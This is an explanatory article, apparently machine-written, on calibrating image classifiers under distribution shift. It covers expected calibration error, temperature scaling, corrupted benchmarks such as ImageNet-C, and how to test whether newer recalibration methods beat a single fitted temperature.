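# Calibrating image classifiers under distribution shift: can accuracy-aware or shift-aware methods beat temperature scaling?

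## Calibration, distribution shift and temperature scaling

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and gives a probability for its choice. People and machines act on the probability as well as the class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the image network has low confidence about whether something blocks the road.

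Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's probabilities and how often it is right. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to meteorology, where a forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of them. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated even on familiar images. In most of the cases that Guo and colleagues measured, confidence and accuracy differed by 4 to 10 percentage points on average. The standard repair, temperature scaling, corrects the probabilities after training with a single number, which engineers fit on images similar to the training set. That number may no longer suit the images the classifier receives in use, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or when a camera operates in fog.

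### From an image to a confidence

Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and fox. The last layer of the network produces one real number for each class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The softmax function turns K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.844.

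### Calibration and how to measure it

One photograph cannot show whether 0.844 was the right number, since the animal either is a cat or is not. Calibration belongs to groups of predictions. If ten predictions all have confidence 0.7 and seven of them are correct, to use the example of Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Guo and colleagues state the general condition for the top prediction as

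P(predicted class is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

Calibration of the full probability vector is a stricter requirement. Among all images that receive the vector (s₁, …, s_K), a share s₁ must belong to class 1, a share s₂ to class 2, and so on. Suppose a classifier gives many images the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, and 70% of them are cats, 10% dogs and 20% foxes. Its top prediction is calibrated, but its full vector is not. Lane points out that this can matter for safety when the right action depends on an unlikely class with severe consequences, such as a tumour that the classifier ranks second. He also notes that most work tests only the top prediction.

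Both conditions contain a probability over images, so they depend on the image distribution as well as the network. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* that a classifier can be calibrated for one distribution and miscalibrated for another. Suppose a network gives confidence 0.9 to its prediction for every image, and is right on 90% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones. The same network is then perfectly calibrated on the sharp images and overconfident by 30 percentage points on the blurred ones.

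The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions by confidence into M bins B₁, …, B_M of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here is an invented case with 100 predictions from a ten-class classifier and three bins.

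| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.115, or 11.5%. Over all 100 images, mean confidence is 0.735 and accuracy is 0.64, a difference of 0.095. This is smaller than the ECE because the lowest bin is underconfident, which partly cancels the overconfidence in the other two. ECE prevents this cancellation by taking the absolute gap in each bin before averaging. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which is one reason to report other measures with it.

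### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

In the standard version, engineers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set, a set of labelled images from the same source as the training images but held out of training. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

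With T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. A temperature above 1 flattens them: at T = 2 the cat photograph gets 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and at T = 0.5 the same photograph gets 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The pattern is general, as one can see by writing the confidence in terms of the lead that the top logit has over each of the others:

confidence = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−(z_max − zⱼ) / T)

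As T grows, every lead shrinks, every term in the sum rises towards 1, and the confidence falls towards 1/K. As T approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1, unless two classes tie for the highest logit.

Temperature scaling is accuracy-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change a classifier's accuracy on any dataset, because it never changes the predicted class. It divides all the logits for an image by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order. The softmax keeps that order too, because it applies an increasing function to each logit and divides the results by their sum.

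Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes the top class. A general linear method, called matrix scaling when applied to the logits, replaces z with Wz + b, where the full matrix W and the vector b are fitted. If such a method never changes the top class, it must multiply all the logits by one positive number and add the same amount to each, and the softmax ignores the added amount. A more flexible method must therefore be nonlinear, or it may change the predicted classes.

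Using a single temperature is simple, but it moves all confidences in the same direction. In the table above, correcting the upper two bins requires T above 1, which makes the ten underconfident images in the lowest bin even more underconfident.

### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution p(x, y) of images x and labels y factors in two ways. It equals p(x)·p(y|x), the distribution of images times the distribution of labels given an image, and also p(y)·p(x|y), the class frequencies times the distribution of images within each class. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training images, while shifted data differ from them in at least one factor.

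Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, but the probability of each label given an image does not. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs of dogs may be tested on photographs of dogs in fog. A classifier that gave the true class probabilities for every possible image would stay calibrated under this shift. Real networks are at best close to calibrated on average over images like those in their training data. A different mix of images changes how much each error counts in that average, so calibration can get worse.

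In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is trained on patients half of whom have a disease, then used in a screening programme where one person in ten has it. An X-ray that deserved a 0.8 probability of disease (odds of four to one) now deserves 0.31 (odds of four to nine). The better prediction is now "healthy", but temperature scaling cannot switch to it because it never changes which class has the highest probability. For the same reason, it can neither harm nor improve accuracy.

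The relation between image and label can also change. Two clinics may use different rules to grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, so the same photograph counts as mild in one and moderate in the other. If the two clinics' photographs are alike, no number of unlabelled images from the second clinic can reveal the difference in grading.

In practice, different kinds of shift usually occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses chest X-ray data in which the scanner, the patient population and the share of diseased patients all change together.

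*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) treats images from outside the task's classes separately. When a network trained on animals and vehicles is shown photographs of house numbers, no answer is correct, so there is no accuracy for its confidence to match. Some recalibration methods still include such unrelated images in the data used for fitting.

### The test images

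Most experiments on calibration under shift use artificially corrupted versions of standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, each with 10,000 test images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images at five severities each, giving 75 corrupted copies of the set. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The paper also introduced a CIFAR-10 version, and CIFAR sets corrupted this way are commonly called CIFAR-C. Because every copy has the same images and labels, researchers can plot calibration error against severity while the class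 mix stays fixed.

Papers use the names CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C for somewhat different tests. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 corruptions in CIFAR-C, and 15 in ImageNet-C plus four for validation. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruptions at all five severities, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses 15 at the highest severity only. Two average errors on ImageNet-C are comparable only if they cover the same corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. The same concern applies to recalibration methods fitted on corrupted images.

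Natural-shift collections contain images that differ for reasons that arise in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues take two of their eight tasks from WILDS, a well-known example.

| Data | What differs from the training images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | artificial corruption | 10, 100 |
| ImageNet-C | artificial corruption | 1,000 |
| CameLyon (WILDS) | staining of tissue slides | 2 |
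| iCam (WILDS) | location, class mix | 182 |
| CXR (chest X-rays) | scanner, patients, class mix | 2 |
| RETINA (eye photographs) | equipment, patients, class mix | 5 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | scanner | 4 |
| Living17, Entity30 | subpopulations within each class | 17, 30 |
| DomainNet | type of image, class mix | 345 |

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on artificial corruptions may not hold on realistic shifts. One reason is that the class mix changes in four of their eight tasks but in none of the corruption sets.

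### Three costs behind one word

A method that improves calibration on shifted images may reduce accuracy, reduce refinement or worsen calibration on ID data. Each of these is usually called a "trade-off", and a method can cause any one of them without the others.

Temperature scaling cannot lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that methods that sort predictions into bins and give each bin a new probability tend to change predicted classes and so reduce accuracy.

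A proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. Examples are negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the probability vector and the actual outcome. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the expected value of a proper score splits into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that an ideal remapping of the probabilities would remove. Refinement error is what remains, and it is large when images of different classes receive the same probabilities.

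Silva Filho and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration and refinement error for ten cases with three classes. Four cases receive the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), of which three belong to class 1 and one to class 2. The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), of which one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The mean Brier score is 0.71, with 0.19 from calibration error and 0.52 from refinement error. A perfect remapping would give the six cases (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) and remove the calibration error, but the six would still share one vector. It would also switch their predicted class from 1 to 2. Changing predicted classes is risky, but here it would raise the number of correct predictions from four to six.

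A classifier can have low calibration error without being useful. Ovadia and colleagues note that a classifier that predicts the overall class frequencies for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, it would have a confidence of 0.1, an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of zero.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the refinement of the full probability vector, because one can always recover the old probabilities from the new ones. But it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose the top class of image A has a logit 1 above that of one rival and far above those of all other classes, while the top class of image B has a logit 3.5 above that of each of nine rivals. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.39. Anyone who sends the least confident images to a human expert would therefore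 send A first at T = 1 but B first at T = 2.

The third drawback is worse calibration on ID data, which occurs because calibration depends on the distribution. Lowering the crude network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 eliminates its calibration error on blurred pictures but raises its error on sharp pictures from zero to 30 points. Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ID data. How much this matters depends on how many ID images the classifier will still receive.

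Two families of methods are meant to improve on standard temperature scaling, which fits one temperature by negative log-likelihood on ID data. Accuracy-aware recalibration uses an objective based on whether predictions are correct, for example by adjusting T until mean confidence equals accuracy. Shift-aware recalibration uses shifted, simulated or unrelated images, or a measure of how unusual each image is. Some methods do both, so their gains may come entirely from the extra data rather than the accuracy-aware objective. The question is whether either family gives lower calibration error on shifted images than standard temperature scaling, and how much it reduces accuracy, refinement and ID calibration.

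## Fitting the standard temperature and seeing it fail under shift

The standard fit takes four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of labelled ID images.
2. Run the trained network on these images once, and save the logits and the true class of each.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the saved logits.
4. Divide the logits of every later image by this T before the softmax, wherever the image comes from.

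Fitting the temperature leaves the network's weights unchanged. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the method for calibrating neural networks, set aside 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. They point out that engineers can use the same held-out images on which they chose the training settings. Once the logits are saved, trying another temperature takes one softmax per image, without rerunning the network.

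Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test images all come from the same distribution. Step 3 uses no shifted images, so step 4 is safe only to the extent that this assumption holds.

### The condition for the best temperature

The algebra is simpler with β = 1/T. For one image with logits z₁, …, z_K and true class y, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p_y = log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βz_y

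and its derivative with respect to β is

Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y

where the pⱼ are the softmax probabilities at that β. The first term is the average of the image's logits, weighted by the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. At the best β the derivative, averaged over the calibration set, is zero. This gives the condition

average of z_y = average of Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the true classes occurred with the probabilities the classifier gives. An overconfident classifier puts too much probability on the classes with the highest logits, so the right side is too large. Raising T lowers the right side until it matches the left, which doesn't depend on T.

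The second derivative with respect to β is Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ)², which is the variance of the logits under the classifier's probabilities. A variance is never negative, so unless the logits are all equal for every image, the slope of the negative log-likelihood rises with β and crosses zero at most once. A search therefore cannot get stuck in a second, worse minimum.

Luo and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that, for any data distribution and any logits, the log-likelihood is a unimodal function of T, meaning that it has a single peak. Guo and colleagues describe the fit as a one-dimensional convex problem, which is accurate for 1/T. The negative log-likelihood need not be convex in T, because it levels off towards log K at high temperatures, but a search can still find the minimum because there is only one.

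Luo and colleagues use golden section search to find the temperature that minimizes the negative log-likelihood. The search starts with an interval, say from 0.5 to 10, and computes the negative log-likelihood at two points inside it, each 61.8% of the interval's length from its farther end. If the left point has the higher value, the minimum cannot lie to its left, so the search discards that part of the interval. Otherwise it discards the part to the right of the right point. The remaining point is already in position for the next round, so each new round needs only one new computation. Fifteen rounds narrow this interval to less than 0.01. Guo and colleagues used a different solver, which needed about 10 iterations and a fraction of a second.

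A finite, positive optimal T exists if the classifier gets at least one calibration image wrong and the logit of the true class is, on average, higher than the mean logit. The second condition is easy to meet, but the first can fail on the training images, so nobody should fit T on them. If every prediction is right, lowering T always gives more probability to the true class, and the search moves towards T = 0.

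Training itself has a similar effect. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by negative log-likelihood on the test images. A temperature above 1 partly corrects this overconfidence.

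### One temperature for two sets of images

Take a classifier with two classes. On every clean image the logit of the predicted class is 4 higher than the other logit, and 90% of the predictions are right. Adding a constant to both logits changes nothing, so let them be 4 and 0. The true class then has logit 4 for 90% of the images and 0 for the rest, an average of 3.6. If c is the confidence, the weighted average of the logits is 4c. The condition becomes 4c = 3.6, so c = 0.9, and the best temperature makes confidence equal to accuracy. (When the logits vary between images, minimising negative log-likelihood and matching mean confidence to accuracy can give different temperatures.)

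With two classes and a margin m between the logits, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)). Setting this equal to the accuracy a and solving for T gives

T = m / log(a / (1 − a))

For the clean images this is 4 / 2.197 = 1.82.

Suppose the images come from a worse camera, and the margin falls to 3 and the accuracy to 0.70. At T = 1.82 the network's confidence falls only to 0.84, which is 14 points too high. The formula gives 3 / 0.847 = 3.54 as the right temperature for these images. This is their oracle temperature, which one can compute only with labelled images from the new camera. At T = 3.54, however, confidence on the clean images drops to 0.76, which is 14 points too low.

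| Temperature | Clean: confidence (accuracy 0.90) | Clean: ECE | Shifted: confidence (accuracy 0.70) | Shifted: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 1.82 (best for clean) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 3.54 (best for shifted) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0 |

No single T calibrates both sets. Fitting on an equal mixture of the two gives T = 2.39, which leaves the clean images underconfident by about 6 points and the shifted ones overconfident by about 8. With 5,000 clean images, chance variation in the measured accuracy typically moves T by about 0.04 in either direction. More clean images would reduce that variation, but T would settle at 1.82, no closer to 3.54.

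The formula also implies that one temperature works for both cameras only if the margin shrinks in the same proportion as log(a / (1 − a)), the log-odds of a correct prediction. Here the log-odds fall by 61%, from 2.197 to 0.847, while the margin falls by only 25%. If the margin had dropped to 1.54, T = 1.82 would have been right for both cameras. How badly a fixed temperature fails therefore depends partly on how far the network's logits shrink when its accuracy drops.

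In this example, the standard temperature still cut the calibration error on the shifted images from 25 points to 14. It helped because the network was overconfident on both the clean and the shifted images, and a temperature above 1 lowers confidence on both. If a network is underconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature is below 1 and will worsen any overconfidence on shifted images.

### Results on familiar images

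Temperature scaling became the standard method through results on test images like the training images. Guo and colleagues trained several kinds of convolutional network, which slide small filters across an image, and measured ECE with 15 bins before and after scaling. The table gives some of their results. ResNet and DenseNet are families of convolutional networks, and the number after each name is the number of layers.

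| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars (196 models) | ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% |

In Guo and colleagues' results, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations of image dataset and network. In the other five, the best method's ECE was lower by 0.6 points or less. These results are slightly less favourable than their statement that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on the image tasks.

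More flexible methods helped little and sometimes made calibration or accuracy worse. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, brought the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 1.32%, almost the same as the single temperature did. Matrix scaling overfitted the calibration set, raising the same network's ECE to 25.49%, and failed to converge on ImageNet. Histogram binning, one of the binning methods that can change predicted classes, brought the ImageNet ResNet's ECE to 4.36% but raised its classification error from 22.3% to 48.1%.

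Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that most of it is general overconfidence that a single number can correct. Their evidence is strong for images from the training distribution, but they tested no shifted images. The worked example shows why their conclusion need not hold under shift. Even if one number can correct the overconfidence on each set of images, the right number may differ between sets.

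### Results on corrupted images

Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling under shift. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, fitted the temperature on held-out clean images, and applied it unchanged to 80 corrupted copies of each test set. They compared the scaled network with the unscaled one and with several methods that average over more than one version of the network, including an ensemble and dropout. The ensemble averaged the predictions of 10 networks, each trained from different random starting weights. Dropout switched off random parts of a single network and averaged its predictions over many runs.

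Temperature scaling had a low ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images, close to that of the other methods, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 corrupted copies.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
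| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error at every quartile. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the median by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%, and on ImageNet by 29% and 21%. It removed a smaller share of the error where the error was largest, as expected if the temperature is too low for the worst images.

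Ensembles did best under heavy corruption. On ImageNet, their upper-quartile calibration error was below the median for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the lower error at the lower quartile, so the ensembles' advantage there came from the harder corrupted copies. This is likely because separately trained networks disagree more on strange images. If one network gives 0.9 to "cat" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", their average can give neither class more than about 0.5, so confidence drops without anyone having to know in advance that the image is unusual. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image, so it cannot respond to such disagreement.

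An ensemble of 10 requires training and running 10 networks, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit. An ensemble may also change the predicted class, and in these tests it was the most accurate method under shift. The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, but temperature scaling can improve only the calibration part. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the median score only from 0.733 to 0.726, while the ensemble reached 0.667.

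Ovadia and colleagues also found that temperature scaling made calibration worse in a test outside image classification. They took a network that predicts ad clicks and randomly replaced some of its input categories. Across the shifted sets, the median ECE was 9.7% without scaling and 11.3% with it. So a temperature fitted on unshifted data often gives some improvement over the unscaled network, but doesn't guarantee it.

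The same mixture of outcomes appears on shifts other than artificial corruptions. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) applied a standard temperature to an ImageNet ResNet-50. ECE fell from 8.8% to 4.8% on the hardest of the three versions of ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected about a decade after the original by much the same procedure. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same classes, it fell from 22.3% to 16.1%. The standard temperature removed nearly half the calibration error on the mild shift and about a quarter on the severe one.

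Salvador and colleagues found almost no benefit from temperature scaling on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. For each of the 12 ordered pairs of styles, they trained a network and fitted the temperature on the first style. ECE on the second style averaged 13.9% both with and without scaling, and scaling raised it in 8 of the 12 cases. The networks had already seen unlabelled images of the second style during training, so this test differs somewhat from the ImageNet ones. Still, the results show that the standard temperature can fail to help even when the unscaled error is large.

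### How the network's design changes the pattern

Ovadia and colleagues used one basic ResNet for each image dataset, so their results don't show whether other networks behave the same way. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared many families of networks on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Two of the families, Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions. ViT processes images with the transformer, an architecture first built for language. The other families include BiT, a group of ResNets trained first on very large image collections and then on ImageNet.

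They fitted T for each network on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and measured ECE on the other 40,000. They also excluded corrupted copies of the 10,000 calibration images from the ImageNet-C tests, so that they never tested on any version of an image used for fitting.

Classification error and ECE generally rose with corruption severity, as in the earlier study. But ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. These networks behave more like the case in the worked example where the margin shrinks in proportion to the log-odds, so a temperature fitted on clean images stays closer to the right one for corrupted images.

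On clean ImageNet, larger networks in most families were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For example, the larger of two ViT networks had a classification error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller. Under strong corruption, however, the larger networks in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling.

Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network brought no gain under medium or strong shift. The two results are compatible because the later study covered a much wider range of network sizes. Its BiT networks alone run from 25 million to 937 million parameters.

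Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is a major cause of the differences between families. They also tested whether the amount of pretraining data could explain the differences, by comparing BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For the smallest BiT design, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. More data made the networks more accurate but didn't bring their ECE into ViT's range. The amount of pretraining data is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since the families also differ in training methods.

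Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean images usually doesn't predict good calibration on shifted ones, while Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated networks on clean images were also among the best on shifted ones. The studies seem to disagree because the first mainly varied the method of estimating uncertainty on one network, and the second varied the network. A low ECE on clean images is weak evidence of good calibration on shifted ones if it comes from a fitted temperature, because almost any network can reach a low ECE that way.

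Accuracy and calibration also moved together under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that in some network families a power law, ECE = a·xᵏ with x the classification error, fits the results across many corruptions. Switching to a more accurate network may therefore improve calibration on shifted images more than finding a better temperature for the old one. The added accuracy may also be more useful to the user. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, one with a classification error 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower, in a task where the user can reject uncertain predictions for a penalty. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every penalty ratio they tried, as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the images.

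Even for ViT and MLP-Mixer, a temperature fitted on clean images left a calibration error that grew with the severity of the corruption. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer networks are underconfident on clean ImageNet images, and that for these networks the standard temperature can make calibration worse under severe shift.

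## Testing whether a method beats temperature scaling

A published table can show a new recalibration method ahead of temperature scaling merely because the new method had extra data, or because the error measure favours its kind of output. A fair test takes six steps:

1. Divide the data by domain, that is, by source or kind of shift (one hospital, say, or one corruption at one severity), and keep some domains for testing only.
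2. Fix all the settings of the new method without using labels from the test domains.
3. Give temperature scaling the same extra data as its rival.
4. Include three reference points: no recalibration, the temperature fitted on ID data, and the oracle temperature.
5. Compute ECE, Brier score, negative log-likelihood, accuracy and a measure of ranking, on ID images as well as shifted ones.
6. Report every domain separately, with an interval for the difference between methods.

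### Dividing the data

If researchers pool all the images and split them at random, the calibration set will contain every kind of shift in the test set, so the test won't show how a method handles an unfamiliar one. The distance between the test domains and the calibration domains also matters. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet-C in two ways, by severity and by type of corruption. In their main experiment, they fitted on clean images and severities 1 and 5, then tested on severities 2 to 4. A method fitted on the thinnest and thickest fog only has to interpolate for the fog in between. Holding out whole types of corruption is harder and closer to real use, where nobody knows the next shift in advance.

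Corrupted datasets also need to be split by photograph, because every corrupted copy contains the same photographs. Yu and colleagues fitted on half the images in some copies of ImageNet-C but tested on all the images in the others, so their test set included other versions of photographs used for fitting. This overlap can hardly affect a single temperature, which cannot memorise photographs, but it could help a more flexible method. Minderer and colleagues avoided it by excluding every version of their calibration images from the test set.

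Trying ten settings and reporting the one with the lowest error on the test domain also leaks information, because it uses the test labels to fit the method. It is better to choose settings on the four extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for validation.

The third step separates the effect of the method from the effect of its data. If a rival method uses labelled blurred images and beats a temperature fitted only on clean images, the blurred images may explain the whole difference. In the earlier example with two cameras, adding images from the worse camera to the calibration set raised the temperature from 1.82 to 2.39, which cut the error on that camera from 14 points to about 8 without changing the method. The rival should therefore be compared with a single temperature fitted by negative log-likelihood on the same clean and blurred images. When the extra images have no labels,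 standard temperature scaling cannot use them, so the test can only measure the combined effect of the images and the method.

### The oracle temperature

The unscaled network belongs in the comparison because the standard temperature sometimes makes calibration worse under shift. When that happens, a method could beat temperature scaling and still leave the network worse calibrated than it was without scaling.

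The oracle temperature, fitted on labelled images from the test domain, shows how much a better choice of temperature could improve calibration. Researchers should fit it on one part of the domain and score all the methods on the rest.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares an ordinary temperature with an oracle temperature for a problem in which the labels change instead of the images. It uses the answers of about 51 people for each CIFAR-10 test image instead of a single correct class. It fits one temperature on ordinary labels and the oracle temperature on half of the test images with the human answers, then compares the two on the other half. The oracle temperature was 26% to 32% higher, but it lowered the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. Temperatures that differ this much can give almost equally good probabilities, so a test should compare the scores. A test of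 distribution shift would use labelled images from the new domain in place of the human answers. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses every image for both fitting and scoring.

Suppose the ECE on a test domain is 14% with the standard temperature, 8% with a new method and 5% with the oracle. A better temperature could lower the ECE by at most nine points, and the new method lowers it by six. If the oracle's ECE were 13%, no single temperature would help much, and only a more flexible method could do much better.

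Methods that give each image its own temperature or change the predicted class can outperform the oracle. Another single temperature may also have a slightly lower ECE than the oracle, because the oracle normally minimises negative log-likelihood, or in Dogah's case the Brier score. A paper should therefore state which loss its oracle minimises.

### Bins and small samples

ECE is estimated from a finite number of images, so it can be far from zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues showed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. They computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins on a million samples of 200 predictions each, and it was systematically large even though the true error was zero.

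The cause is chance variation within each bin. If a bin has n images and a true accuracy of a, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n). ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so these deviations add up across bins instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected gap in a bin is about 0.8 standard deviations.

If 200 images are split into ten bins of 20, and confidence and true accuracy are both very close to 0.80 in every bin, the measured accuracy in each bin has a standard deviation of 0.089. The measured ECE will therefore be about 0.07 on average, although the true error is zero. With 10,000 images, or 1,000 in each bin, it would be about 0.01.

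If another method leaves the same classifier overconfident by 14 points in every bin, its ECE on 200 images averages about 0.145, close to the true 0.14. Nearly all its gaps have the same sign, so the chance deviations mostly cancel. A small test set therefore exaggerates the error of the best method most, and here it makes a perfect recalibration look only about twice as good as a poor one. Roelofs and colleagues also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Lane notes that even with the two least biased estimators in that study, it takes at least 500 images to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

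The number of bins matters for the same reason. More bins leave fewer images in each, and Lane points out that for a fixed number of images, the standard binned measures rise as bins are added. But too few bins hide errors. For example, merging the three bins in the table of 100 predictions near the start would lower the ECE from 0.115 to 0.095. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, whereas Yu and colleagues used 100 for ImageNet-C and 20 for their other datasets, so their ECE values are not directly comparable.

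Several changes reduce the bias. In all the comparisons by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of images gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. A debiased estimator also subtracts an estimate of how much chance adds in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues propose the monotonic sweep, which uses bins with equal numbers of images and increases the number of bins one at a time until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. This method assumes that more confident predictions are more accurate, which the paper justifies partly by taking shifts between datasets to be negligible. The debiased estimator therefore seems safer for a test of shift.

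The choice of estimator can change which method wins. Roelofs and colleagues used different estimators to choose between temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which maps old probabilities to new ones through a rising step function. Across ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, choosing by ordinary ECE matched their reference choice for three networks, which is no better than choosing at random among the three methods. Choosing by the sweep matched it for seven. The reference is also an estimate, based on smooth curves fitted to the networks' predictions.

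### When low calibration error means little

ECE also does not measure refinement, and a larger test set and better bins would not fix this. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrate the problem with a deliberately useless method. They measure a network's accuracy on a calibration set and then give every test image that number as its confidence. They keep the predicted classes the same and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

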